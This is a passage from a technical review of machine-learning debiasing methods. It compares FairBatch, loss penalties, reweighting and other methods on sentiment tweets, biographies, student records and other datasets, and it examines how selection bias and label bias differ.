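At a training ratio of 0.8, u starts at 0.1. With δ = 0.005, it takes 30 passes to reach 0.25, where the happy tweets are balanced. If SAE tweets still have the higher loss, u continues to rise, so FairBatch can keep correcting a gap that remains after the cells are balanced. Roh and colleagues prove that, for a single gap and under conditions that convex losses usually meet, u moves toward the best value until it is within one step of it. To equalise errors in both classes, they use a separate share for each class and update only the share for the class with the larger gap. The proof doesn't cover that case or neural networks in general.

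FairBatch left a smaller disparity between genders than fixed weights did on two tabular datasets. Disparity here means the largest difference between one gender's true positive rate and the overall rate. On COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants and whether they reoffended, fixed weights reduced the disparity from 0.239 to 0.137, and FairBatch reduced it to 0.022 without lowering accuracy. On census data about income, fixed weights raised the disparity from 0.054 to 0.134, while FairBatch lowered it to 0.011.

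The fixed weights failed on the census data partly because they were designed for a different aim. They make label and group independent in the training data, which favours demographic parity, and the parity disparity did fall from 0.125 to 0.052.

### The two equal-opportunity losses

Shen and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective. Their within-class loss compares each cell with the average for its class, L(y):

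L + λ Σ |L(y, z) − L(y)|.

Their global loss compares each cell with the average for the whole dataset:

L + λ Σ |L(y, z) − L|.

Both methods reweight the data, with weights that change during training. With two groups, the class average lies between the groups' losses, so the within-class penalty for happy tweets is λ times the difference between the two dialects' losses. It adds λ to the influence of the cell with the higher loss and subtracts λ from the other. At a training ratio of 0.8, happy SAE tweets start with an influence of 0.1 and happy AAE tweets with 0.4. A λ of 0.15 makes both 0.25. A λ of 0.5 makes them 0.6 and −0.1, so training makes the model worse on happy AAE tweets until their loss is higher, and then the signs swap. FairBatch can't give a cell negative influence, because a sampling share can't be negative.

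The global loss also depends on differences between classes. Suppose 90% of the tweets are happy and the loss is 0.3 for happy tweets and 0.9 for sad ones, in both dialects. The within-class penalty is zero, but the overall average is 0.36, so the global penalty is λ × (2 × 0.06 + 2 × 0.54) = 1.2λ, and training puts more weight on the sad tweets.

Equal losses don't guarantee equal true positive rates. If a model gives every happy AAE tweet a 60% chance of being happy, its true positive rate for those tweets is 100% and its average loss is 0.51. If it gives nine in ten happy SAE tweets a 95% chance and the rest a 1% chance, the average loss is also 0.51, but the true positive rate is 90%.

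Shen and colleagues also tested separately the two halves of the within-class penalty, which raise the weight of the worse cell and lower the weight of the better one. On tweets, either half alone left a gap of about 0.14, compared with 0.11 for both together. On biographies, raising the worse cell's weight alone left a gap of 0.09, compared with 0.13 for the full penalty, while lowering the better cell's weight alone widened the gap to 0.19.

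### Eight methods on the standard tweets

Han and colleagues compared these five methods with three from the previous section: adversarial training, its variant with diverse adversaries, and INLP. Their downsampling uses conditional balance and their reweighting uses joint balance. The two kinds of balance are identical on the standard 80/20 tweets but differ when one class is more common than the other.

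The table lists their results on the 80/20 tweets in order of DTO, which measures the combined shortfall in accuracy and fairness. The last column gives the DTO calculated from the accuracies and gaps that Shen and colleagues had reported for the same dataset.

| Method | Accuracy | Fairness | DTO, Han | DTO, Shen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse adversaries | 75.65 | 89.94 | 26.34 | 39.8 |
| Global loss | 75.60 | 89.83 | 26.43 | 27.3 |
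| Within-class loss | 75.09 | 90.70 | 26.59 | 27.2 |
| Adversarial training | 75.12 | 90.40 | 26.67 | not tested |
| FairBatch | 74.96 | 90.49 | 26.79 | 28.7 |
| Downsampling | 75.92 | 86.88 | 27.43 | 28.1 |
| Reweighting | 75.96 | 86.18 | 27.73 | 28.0 |
| INLP | 73.18 | 82.04 | 32.28 | 45.8 |
| Unmitigated | 72.49 | 60.79 | 47.90 | 48.9 |

All eight methods improved both accuracy and fairness on the balanced test set. Diverse adversaries ranked first and reweighting seventh, ahead of only INLP. Reweighting had the highest accuracy, but its fairness gap was about four points larger than that of diverse adversaries.

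The adversarial methods lead because of tuning. In the earlier experiment by Shen and colleagues, they were far behind reweighting, with a gap of 0.31 versus 0.10. That experiment tried seven values of the main setting and selected models that stayed close to the best achievable accuracy, whereas Han and colleagues ran 60 trials and selected models by DTO. Reweighting and downsampling have no extra settings to tune, and their scores hardly differ between the two papers.

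The lead also requires much longer training. In *Balancing out Bias*, training with diverse adversaries took 109 times as long as ordinary training on the tweets, while downsampling took 0.8 times as long. A developer who doesn't have the resources for a long search would have good reason to choose one of the simple methods even at this ratio.

### How the ranking reverses when one class is rare

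Han and colleagues then ran four sweeps on the tweets, all with the same balanced test set.

| What varied | What stayed fixed | Best accuracy and DTO | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ratio, 0.2 to 0.8 | Equal classes | Most methods similar | Stable except for INLP and the unmitigated model |
| Share of happy tweets, 0.2 to 0.8 | Training ratio of 0.5 | Reweighting and global loss | Between about 0.82 and 0.90 for all models |
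| Training ratio, 0.1 to 0.9 | 90% happy | Reweighting and global loss | Stable only for downsampling, reweighting and global loss |
| Share of happy tweets, 0.1 to 0.9 | Training ratio of 0.9 | Reweighting and global loss | Fairly stable except for INLP and the unmitigated model |

Reweighting ranked near the bottom on the standard dataset but was one of the two best methods in all three sweeps with unequal classes. Diverse adversaries, the best method on the standard dataset, lost their lead in those sweeps. This reversal is the paper's strongest evidence that one training distribution is not enough to compare debiasing methods.

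With equal classes, most methods performed about equally well throughout the sweep over the training ratio, so that sweep alone would not have revealed how class balance affects them. Researchers who study label-group correlation should repeat the sweep with at least one other class balance, as Han and colleagues did with 90% happy tweets.

The earlier tweet model shows why the two best-performing methods do well. Suppose 90% of the training tweets are happy and dialect is uncorrelated with sentiment. The best classifier for these data recognises 98.2% of happy tweets and 46.1% of sad ones, in both dialects. There is no TPR gap, so conditional balance and the within-class loss have nothing to correct, and accuracy on a balanced test set stays at 72.1%. Reweighting by joint balance removes the classifier's bias towards the more common class and raises accuracy to 84.1%, which lowers the DTO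 from 27.9 to 15.9 without changing fairness.

If 90% of the test tweets were happy, the classifier without class balancing would be 93.0% accurate and the reweighted one still 84.1%, so the ranking would flip again. The higher accuracy of reweighting and the global loss therefore partly reflects the test set's equal class sizes. The two methods' stable fairness in the third sweep is better evidence that they handle group bias well, because true positive rates don't depend on the class sizes in the test set.

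INLP had trouble even with equal classes. Its fairness varied with the training ratio, as in the previous section's experiments. Han and colleagues point out that its group classifiers, like the adversaries, can learn badly from skewed data, and that removing what a biased classifier has found then reduces the gap less. They also attribute the weaker results of the adversaries and INLP on tweets to these methods ignoring the target label. That can't be the whole explanation, since the adversaries did best at 0.8, where label and group are strongly correlated.

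### Biographies and Facebook posts

On the biographies, the ranking of the methods changed again. Under joint balance, the global loss did best when both the class sizes and the gender split were skewed. Under conditional balance, the two adversarial methods did best, and the global loss was less fair than the within-class loss. Han and colleagues attribute this last result to the global loss also being designed to equalise the professions. They also found that methods that equalise losses work less well with 28 classes than with two, because there are many more differences to reduce at once.

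Downsampling lost accuracy because it discards so much data. The 30,000 training biographies are split roughly equally among the professions, but only 7% of the dietitians are men. To keep the professions equally common, the small number of male dietitians must limit how many biographies are kept from every other profession. When the training data has the original gender proportions, downsampling keeps about 4,300 biographies. When the data is already gender-balanced, it keeps nearly all 30,000.

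FairBatch has no results at the two most extreme settings under joint balance, α = 1.75 and α = 2. It stopped with an error when a batch contained no examples from one of the cells, because it could not calculate that cell's loss. With batches of 1,024 from 30,000 biographies, a cell of 30 examples would be missing from about 36% of ordinary random batches. Averaging losses over several batches could work around this, but FairBatch would still have nothing to sample from a cell with no examples at all.

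The third task was regression. The models predicted a Facebook post's valence, or how positive it is, on a scale from 1 to 9. The dataset had 2,883 posts, and the protected attribute was the author's gender. Because a continuous score has no classes, Han and colleagues sorted the posts into equal-sized bins by score and treated the bins as classes for debiasing. They measured performance by the Pearson correlation between predicted and true scores, and fairness by how similar this correlation was for men and women.

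| Method | Correlation × 100 | Fairness | DTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 70.46 | 88.54 | 31.68 |
| Adversarial training | 69.41 | 85.81 | 33.72 |
| Diverse adversaries | 69.02 | 85.66 | 34.14 |
| FairBatch | 68.25 | 85.18 | 35.04 |
| Within-class loss | 65.88 | 85.05 | 37.25 |
| Global loss | 65.37 | 85.03 | 37.73 |
| Reweighting | 63.69 | 84.73 | 39.39 |
| Unmitigated | 63.38 | 85.18 | 39.50 |

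INLP ranked first, although it was the weakest method on tweets. Han and colleagues suggest that its linear structure suits a small dataset, while the more complex methods overfit. They conclude that debiasing can substantially improve fairness in regression, but the table supports this only for INLP. The adversarial methods improved fairness by about half a point, and the other four did not improve it. Their lower DTO comes from better predictions.

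Downsampling is missing from this table. On a related task, predicting the emotional intensity of the same posts, it produced a correlation of 0.00, compared with 0.63 for the unmitigated model. Downsampling left almost no training data because some combinations of score and gender had so few posts. Its fairness score on that task still looked normal because its predictions were equally poor for both genders.

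### When the correlation changes after training

FairBatch and the equal-opportunity losses equalise errors on the training data. Roh and colleagues asked in 2023 what happens to such methods under a correlation shift, when the correlation between label and group differs between training and deployment. For example, training at a ratio of 0.8 and testing on balanced data shifts the correlation from 0.6 to 0.

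They show that the correlation limits what any fair classifier can achieve. Suppose a model satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds to within ε. Then, for two groups z and z′,

|P(y = 1 | z) − P(y = 1 | z′)| × |TPR − FPR| ≤ 2ε,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates in one group. The first factor is the correlation in the balanced design, and the second measures how well the model separates the classes. For a model with a TPR of 0.84 and an FPR of 0.16, ε must be at least 0.20 on 80/20 data but only 0.07 on 60/40 data. A method that trains on 80/20 data therefore has to accept a worse compromise between accuracy and fairness. If the model is then used on 60/40 data, it keeps that compromise even though a better one is available.

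This limit applies to demographic parity, with or without equalized odds. It doesn't apply to equalized odds alone, because a perfect classifier satisfies that criterion at any correlation. But Roh and colleagues found in simulations that the trade-off for equalized odds also worsens as the correlation rises, because real classifiers make mistakes.

Their remedy is to resample the training data to the deployment correlation first, and only then apply a debiasing method. They look for new cell shares w′ that are as close as possible to the original shares w, by minimising

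Σ (w′ − w)²,

on the condition that the difference in P(y = 1) between the groups matches the deployment data. The class and group totals may change by a small set amount, 0.1 in their experiments. For 80/20 tweets and a deployment correlation of 0.3, keeping the totals fixed gives large cells of 32.5% and small cells of 17.5%. This is the same as giving the tweets weights of 0.81 and 1.75. If the deployment correlation is zero, the weights are 0.625 and 2.5, exactly those of ordinary reweighting.

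Roh and colleagues tested this with three debiasing methods on data where the correlation between label and group was half as strong in the test set as in the training set. The table shows unfairness, measured as the largest difference between a group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate. Fairness constraints add an unfairness penalty to the loss.

| Data and method | Method alone | After ordinary reweighting | After resampling to the test correlation |
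|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, fairness constraints | 0.038 | 0.079 | 0.034 |
| Synthetic, adversarial training | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0.017 |
| Synthetic, FairBatch | 0.048 | 0.055 | 0.003 |
| COMPAS, fairness constraints | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.037 |
| COMPAS, adversarial training | 0.054 | 0.092 | 0.045 |
| COMPAS, FairBatch | 0.038 | 0.094 | 0.027 |

Resampling to the test correlation helped in every row, although some differences on COMPAS were smaller than the variation between random seeds. Ordinary reweighting made every method less fair. It is designed to bring the correlation to zero, but these test data still had half of the original correlation, so it overcorrected. On the synthetic data, FairBatch also reached 0.003 when trained directly on the test distribution, so resampling fully restored the fairness lost to the shift.

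Resampling helps more when the correlation between class labels and demographic groups differs more between training and test data. When the test correlation was 10% of the training correlation, resampling reduced FairBatch's unfairness from 0.108 to 0.003.

The remedy requires some deployment data with known labels and groups, though a small sample can be enough. Roh and colleagues trained on census records from the 1990s and tested on records from the 2010s. Using a sample of 1,000 people, they estimated the new difference in P(y = 1) as 0.140, close to the true value of 0.147. The method also tolerates some error in the assumed correlation. When the true test correlation was 60% of the training correlation, resampling still improved fairness as long as the researchers assumed a value above 30%. But labels often arrive late or not at all, for example when a lender never learns whether a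 rejected applicant would have repaid.

An older experiment on hate speech also supports balancing the data before debiasing. Iftimie and Zinn (2020) applied two forms of adversarial training to tweets in two dialects, labelled normal, spam, abusive or hateful (*Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*). When the label distribution differed between the dialects, neither method reduced the differences in false positives much. When they gave both dialects the same label distribution, the gap in the rate of correctly recognised normal tweets narrowed from 0.199 to 0.135 with one method and 0.150 with the other. However, the difference between the dialects' rates of predicted abuse grew, and the benefit disappeared when they merged the labels into two classes.

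### Do later comparisons find a winner?

Han and colleagues concluded in 2022 that no debiasing method is best under all conditions. Later comparisons with other methods and kinds of data have reached the same conclusion.

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested six methods on a version of BERT trained to detect hate speech. They retrained the language model itself, unlike most of the tweet experiments. They measured disparities by race, gender and religion in accuracy, false positives and false negatives. They also measured how much a prediction changed when they swapped the group mentioned in a comment. No method improved all of these measures. For example, balancing the combinations of group and class reduced the gender disparity in false negatives from 12.0 to 7.3 points but raised the gender disparity in false positives from 0.03 to 0.99.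 Instructing a newer model, Qwen3-4B, to be fair also had mixed effects.

Improving every one of these figures is hard. A disparity of 0.03 points can hardly fall further, so nearly any change to the model will increase it. In such cases, the size of the gains and losses is more informative than a method's failure to improve every figure.

*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) comes closer to a sweep. It varies one source of bias at a time, sets the others to zero and ranks five methods on four fairness metrics. No method was consistently best, and on one metric the rankings reversed from one type of bias to another. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* found no method that was best overall on seven datasets, and a carefully tuned unmitigated model was often competitive. However, it selected the unmitigated model by DTO and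 the debiasing methods by a different rule, so the comparison is not quite even.

The most discouraging results come from *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026), which tested twelve techniques, including reweighting, both alone and in combination, on seven types of model. The task was to predict which of 11,160 patients with an irregular heartbeat would have a stroke within two years, and the groups were combinations of race and gender.

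| | Single methods | Combined methods |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reduced the equalized-odds difference | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Average change in that difference | +0.072 | +0.163 |
| Average change in AUC | −0.011 | −0.048 |

About three quarters of the runs therefore failed to reduce the difference. It grew on average, and more with combined methods than with single ones. The same techniques did much better on synthetic data, where single methods reduced the difference by 0.018 on average and combinations by 0.033. Unlike the real data, each synthetic dataset had been designed by Souligne and colleagues around the kind of bias that a particular method is meant to correct.

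Two features of the stroke data probably added to the failures. First, the test patients came from other states and later years than the training patients. Their stroke rate was 14.8%, compared with 7.1% in training, and 28% were Black, compared with 9%. This put methods that assume training and deployment data are alike at a disadvantage. Second, the test set was small. If stroke rates were similar across groups, it included about 50 strokes among Black women and 50 among Black men, so a true positive rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Some of the apparent harms and successes could therefore be noise. One of the best combinations, reweighting followed by an ensemble trained on group-balanced samples, cut the difference from 0.063 to 0.014, but it was picked from many runs.

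In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of the data that predict whether a debiasing method will work. They trained 5,440 models, using seven debiasing methods and a baseline on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Many interventions changed the scores by no more than 0.01. The methods' rankings varied widely, and some methods failed to run on some datasets.

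They then trained a second set of models to predict each method's results from the properties of the dataset. How easily the group could be predicted from the other features mattered for all seven methods. Differences between the groups in the share of positive labels mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others. In the tweet model, these two properties correspond to the accuracy of the dialect cue and the training ratio, which determine the size of the gap before any debiasing. The 136 cases differ in many other ways, so the analysis can't show that either property causes a method to succeed or fail, but varying the training ratio while holding everything else fixed can test the effect of that ratio directly.

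## Adding bias by dropping examples or by changing labels

Researchers usually vary the correlation between sentiment and dialect by dropping tweets, which leaves the remaining labels unchanged. They can produce the same correlation by changing labels, which makes some of them false. Both methods can give the same number of tweets for each combination of sentiment and dialect, but a classifier learns different things from the two training sets, and a correction that repairs one can damage the other.

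### Same counts, different corrections

Suppose fair data contain equal numbers of happy and sad tweets in each dialect. One researcher starts with 40,000 tweets for each combination of dialect and sentiment, then drops three quarters of the happy SAE and sad AAE tweets. Another starts with 25,000 for each combination, then relabels 60% of the sad AAE tweets as happy and 60% of the happy SAE tweets as sad.

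| Cell | Before dropping | Before relabelling | Training set, either way | False labels after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy AAE | 40,000 | 25,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 |
| Happy SAE | 40,000 | 25,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Sad AAE | 40,000 | 25,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Sad SAE | 40,000 | 25,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 |

In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) derive how each procedure changes the probabilities a classifier learns. Selection bias multiplies each group's odds of a positive label by a fixed factor, which here is 4 for the odds that an AAE tweet is labeled happy. Label bias changes the probability linearly. If an AAE tweet has a true probability P of being happy, it is labeled happy with probability 0.6 + 0.4P.

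If an AAE tweet is ambiguous, with a probability P = 0.5 of being labelled "happy", dropping examples and changing labels both raise that probability to 80%. If the tweet is clearly sad, with P = 0.05, dropping examples raises it to 17% and changing labels raises it to 62%. A classifier trained on the relabelled data therefore predicts "happy" for even the saddest AAE tweets.

The next table shows the results of applying the earlier tweet model to both training sets. It gives accuracy on balanced test tweets with true labels and the TPR gap for happy tweets (AAE minus SAE).

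| Correction | Examples dropped | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8%, gap 0.33 | 50.0%, gap 1.00 |
| Reweighting all cells to equal size | 84.1%, gap 0 | 84.1%, gap 0 |
| Forcing demographic parity on the training data | 78.5%, gap −0.34 | 84.1%, gap 0 |

Parity is the right target after relabelling, because only the labels have changed and half the tweets in each dialect are still happy. After dropping examples, however, 80% of the AAE training tweets really are happy. The correct classifier labels 70% of the AAE tweets and 30% of the SAE tweets in that training set happy, so forcing the two shares to match reverses the gap. Favier and colleagues prove that if selection favours one group and disadvantages the other, even the fair model normally violates parity on the biased data.

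Reweighting fixes both columns only because the relabelling was symmetrical. Many studies assume one-sided errors instead. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) gives the example of a biased hiring manager scoring CVs, and models the bias by changing positive labels in one group to negative with a fixed probability. If the researcher again relabels 60% of the happy SAE tweets but no others, the result depends on the kind of weights. Reweighing, a common version of reweighting, makes label and group independent but keeps the overall class sizes. Here it leaves a gap of 0.13, but it would leave none if the same counts had come from dropping examples.

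*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) weights examples using an estimate of the label bias rather than the cell sizes. It proves that, under its assumptions about how the labels became biased, training on suitably weighted examples is equivalent to training on the true labels.

### Adding bias to student records

In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) compared the effects of dropping examples and changing labels on real data. They chose records in which men and women passed about equally often and treated these records as fair. They then added bias to the training set and scored the models on both fair and biased versions of the test set.

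One source, Student, covers 649 students taking a Portuguese course. The other covers online students at the Open University, 7,040 in a science course and 7,632 in a social science course. The models predict who passes. Boys and men, who passed slightly less often, play the part of the unprivileged group. The researchers added four kinds of bias:

- **Label bias** subtracts β × scale from the score of every unprivileged student, where scale is half the range of scores, and adds random noise. The pass mark then turns scores into labels. If grades run from 0 to 20, a β of 0.3 costs each boy 3 points, so a boy with 12 fails when the pass mark is 10.
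- **Random selection** drops a share of the unprivileged group at random.
- **Self-selection** also drops unprivileged students, but mostly those with low scores, as when women apply for a job in a male-dominated field only if they are highly qualified.
- **Malicious selection** drops the same share of unprivileged students who passed and of privileged students who failed.

Malicious selection is closest to the 80/20 design. If all four cells start equal, dropping a share u gives a training ratio of 1/(2 − u), so dropping one third gives 60/40 and dropping three quarters gives 80/20. Legast and colleagues tested levels from 0 to 0.9, which would take the ratio from 0.5 to 0.91.

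Men make up 82% of the science students, so dropping three quarters of the men who passed and of the women who failed also lowers the overall pass rate from 48% to about 30%. The experiment therefore varies class balance along with the correlation between gender and passing.

### Why label bias does more harm

Without debiasing, label bias severely reduced both accuracy and fairness in these experiments. Random selection did little except shrink the training set. When the model could use records of students' online activity, self-selection and malicious selection also had little effect on the Open University data, except at extreme levels. When Legast and colleagues gave the model only nine background features, such as region and previous education, the same kinds of selection clearly made it less fair. This fits the tweet model, in which the same skew does more harm when the task is harder.

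*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports an even sharper contrast on seven other datasets. Ceccon and colleagues either dropped members of the disadvantaged group at random or changed some of that group's positive labels to negative. The table shows the TPR gap for six of their eight combinations of dataset and group. The last column gives the AUC of a classifier that predicts the group from the other features.

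| Data and group | No added bias | 80% of group dropped | 20% of positives changed | 80% of positives changed | AUC for group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, gender | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Census income, marital status | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Chest X-rays, gender | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Community crime rates, ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
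| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Census employment, ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.68 |

Even removing the disadvantaged group entirely widened the gap significantly in only two of the eight cases. Changing labels widened the gap most where the other features predicted group membership well. In the employment data, where they predicted it poorly, the true positive rate also fell for the advantaged group, as in the analysis by Jones and colleagues.

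Dropping a group's members at random changes the group's size but not its share of positives, and in the tweet model only that share affects the thresholds. Changing labels alters the share directly. The two columns therefore compare a bias that creates a correlation between label and group with one that doesn't, so they don't show that dropping examples is harmless in a correlation sweep. The worked example compares the two biases at equal correlation, and label bias still does more harm there, with a gap of 1.00 against 0.33.

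*Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (2021) found no clear decline in performance as selection bias grew, although performance did decline as label bias grew. But it raised the selection parameter only from 1.01 to 1.1, on data that already had label errors, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of a skew as strong as 80/20.

Ceccon and colleagues also found that, with 20% of the positives mislabelled, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training reduced the gap in six of eight cases, but in five of those six the change was smaller than its standard deviation. Legast and colleagues found gaps near zero when they left the unprivileged group out under malicious selection, though accuracy fell on the small Student datasets. Leaving a group out can work only if what a model learns about one group also holds for the other.

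Experiments on face photographs show that the harm from label bias can grow quickly. In *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise gender in three face datasets, with label bias at 20% and 40%. The groups were defined by race in two datasets and by heavy make-up in the third, LFW-A. Each entry gives accuracy and the equal-opportunity gap.

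| Collection | Ordinary training, 20% | Ordinary training, 40% | FairBatch, 40% | Fair-BADS-W, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | 84.8%, 0.09 | 77.0%, 0.29 | 72.1%, 0.29 | 78.7%, 0.31 |
| LFW-A | 88.4%, 0.04 | 82.1%, 0.19 | 78.0%, 0.18 | 85.9%, 0.05 |
| FairFace | 71.6%, 0.20 | 65.6%, 0.40 | 62.9%, 0.36 | 66.2%, 0.35 |

At the 40% level, FairBatch lowered accuracy by three to five points and narrowed the gap only slightly or not at all. This result is plausible because FairBatch equalises losses measured against the biased labels. Fair-BADS-W, a method from the same paper, learns a weight for each example using a small set of fairly labelled ones. It helped greatly on LFW-A, but on UTKFace its gap was no smaller than with ordinary training.

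### Which methods repair which bias

Legast and colleagues tested eight debiasing methods that act before or after training. They left out methods that change the training objective, because those can favour the least qualified members of a minority over better qualified ones. The table summarises their results for random forests, scored on fair data. "Reverse unfairness" means unfairness to the privileged group. The last row combines two methods with similar results.

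| Method | What it does | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Weights the training examples | Mostly helped | Helped a lot | Helped a lot |
| Massaging | Changes borderline training labels until both groups have equal pass rates | Helped fairness more than accuracy | Reverse unfairness | Much more unfairness |
| Unawareness | Removes the group from the inputs | Helped, unless most students were affected | Among the best | Among the best |
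| Equalized-odds post-processing | Changes some predictions at random to equalise error rates | Often harmful at low levels | Mixed | Mixed |
| Calibrated equalized odds | Gives some people their group's average score | Neutral or harmful | Increasingly harmful | No improvement |
| Reject option, parity | Changes uncertain predictions until both groups pass equally often | Best at moderate and high levels | Increasing reverse unfairness | Harmful |
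| Reject option, equal opportunity or average odds | Changes uncertain predictions until error rates match | Partial help | Mixed | Harmful |

Massaging and the parity-based reject option fail under malicious selection because, as in the worked example, they force parity on data in which the fair model violates it. Self-selection causes a different problem by removing weak unprivileged students, which makes their group look better than it is. Both methods change labels only in that group's favour, which makes the error larger.

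Unawareness probably succeeded because gender had little to do with passing in this data. Legast and colleagues expect the method to do worse when other features reveal the group. It can't be used on tweets, since the dialect is in the text.

The good results for reweighing are less certain than the table suggests. Favier and colleagues tested it with random forests on artificial data and found that it fell short under selection bias. They suspected that random forests respond weakly to weights, but that doesn't explain why reweighing worked for Legast and colleagues, who also used random forests. It may have worked there because selection had done little damage to many of the student models, leaving less bias to correct.

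Parity-based methods can work despite selection bias if they have better information about the population. *Unlocking Fairness*, by Wick, Panda and Tristan, found in simulations that selection bias undermined methods that measured parity on the biased data. A version that measured it on an unbiased, unlabeled sample stayed accurate and fair as the bias grew. Someone who can collect representative texts but can't afford to label them could use the same approach.

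### Scoring on biased test data

A model that has learned a bias looks accurate on test data with the same bias. Suppose the test tweets in the worked example are mislabeled in the same way as the training tweets. A classifier that labels every AAE tweet happy and every SAE tweet sad is then 80% accurate, while the one with the correct thresholds is 64% accurate. Measured against the true labels, the first is 50% accurate and the second 84%.

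The student data showed the same reversal. With label bias in the science course, the reject option based on parity or equal opportunity did best on fair test data but looked poor on biased data. Massaging, unawareness and equalized-odds post-processing looked good on the biased data but lost a lot of accuracy on the fair data.

Under malicious selection, the most successful methods hardly changed the parity difference measured on biased data. Reweighing appeared to lower accuracy without improving parity, although it improved both on fair data.

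Label bias distorts only the scores that compare predictions with labels, such as accuracy and equalized odds. The demographic parity difference stays correct because it uses only predictions. Selection bias distorted all five scores that Legast and colleagues used, but the distortion was smaller than what label bias caused in accuracy and equalized odds.

*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) shows how scoring methods on biased labels can lead to choosing the wrong one. It compared five algorithms for choosing which examples to collect next. The algorithm that picks the examples the model is least sure about had the smallest gender gap in accuracy when judged by the observed labels, but the largest when judged by what the labels were supposed to measure. *ABCFair* (2024) found a similar reversal on school data that has both biased and unbiased labels. Methods that looked better on the biased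 labels did worse on the unbiased ones.

A sweep that drops examples adds no false labels to its test set, so it avoids this problem unless the original labels were biased.

### Does the trade-off between accuracy and fairness disappear?

Legast and colleagues conclude that fairness and accuracy don't conflict on fair test data, since several methods improved both. Wick and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from simulations. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) proved that there is always some ideal distribution on which one classifier is both as accurate and as fair as possible, although the same classifier can show a trade-off on the biased data.

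Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, start from the opposite position, that fairness constraints generally reduce accuracy for a given distribution. They write that the size of the reduction depends on the data, the fairness criterion and how much unfairness is allowed. They estimate the lowest error possible at each level of unfairness from each person's group and probability of a positive label.

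These positions are compatible because an ideal distribution can differ from the true one. The tweet model shows what happens when every label is true but the dialects may differ. The table gives the highest possible accuracy under each requirement.

| True data | No requirement | Equal true positive rates in both classes | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialects alike | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
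| 60% of AAE and 40% of SAE tweets happy | 84.6% | 84.1% | 81.9% |
| Half of each happy, but SAE harder to classify (means of ±0.7) | 80.0% | 75.8% | 80.0% |

Fairness does not lower accuracy in the first row because the groups are alike. Legast and colleagues justify that assumption by the similar pass rates in their data, but the third row shows that equal pass rates are not enough. Two groups can pass equally often while the available features predict success better for one of them, and equalising the error rates then lowers accuracy.

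The choice of datasets also favours their conclusion. They left the original Student data out of the comparison of methods because the groups differed too much, by 5.7 percentage points. Instead, they used a version with 117 girls who passed removed, which lowered the girls' pass rate from about 87% to 81%. If girls really did do better in that course, removing them introduced selection bias into this "fair" dataset.

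Equalized-odds post-processing usually made models less accurate when it made them fairer, even on fair test data. The experiments are good evidence that undoing a known bias can improve both accuracy and fairness, but they don't show that models can be made fairer without losing accuracy where groups truly differ. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) likewise found that the trade-off between the two can be negligible in some situations but is clear when the data contain historical bias.

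Outside an experiment, the true distribution is unknown, and sometimes many of the labels are too. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers data in which past decisions determined whose outcomes were recorded. The best possible combinations of accuracy and fairness then depend on the missing labels, so the data can only narrow them down. In some cases, the paper's method can still produce an algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are.

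The data can also contain hints about which bias is present. Favier and colleagues assume a fair world in which people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label, whatever their group. In one of their invented examples, the chance is 3/4 for men and 1/2 for women with a master's degree, and 1 for men and 2/3 for women with a doctorate. The women's chance is two thirds of the men's at both levels, which fits label bias. Selection bias would instead multiply the odds by the same factor at both levels, and no finite factor turns a chance of 1 into 2/3.

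This test requires accurate probabilities for each group at every combination of features, which real datasets rarely provide. It also depends on the assumption about the fair world, because a real difference between the groups could follow the same straight line. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that differ.

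## Running the test on images and on examples in a prompt

In data about people, it can be hard to know whether two groups really differ. With images, researchers can rule out a difference by adding the group attribute themselves. They can colour the background of any handwritten digit red or blue without changing the digit, whereas changing a tweet's dialect means changing its words and perhaps its meaning. The group labels contain no errors, and researchers can create enough examples of every combination of digit and colour. The drawback is that a background colour is much simpler than a dialect or a gender, and a network can recognise it almost perfectly.

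### Digits on coloured backgrounds

For *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021) built the CI-MNIST dataset from 50,000 training images of handwritten digits. The model must tell even digits from odd ones, and the background colour is the protected attribute. Each image also has a small grey box at the top left or top right. The researchers can separately set how strongly the colour and the box's position correlate with the label, and how rare one colour is. The test set is always balanced.

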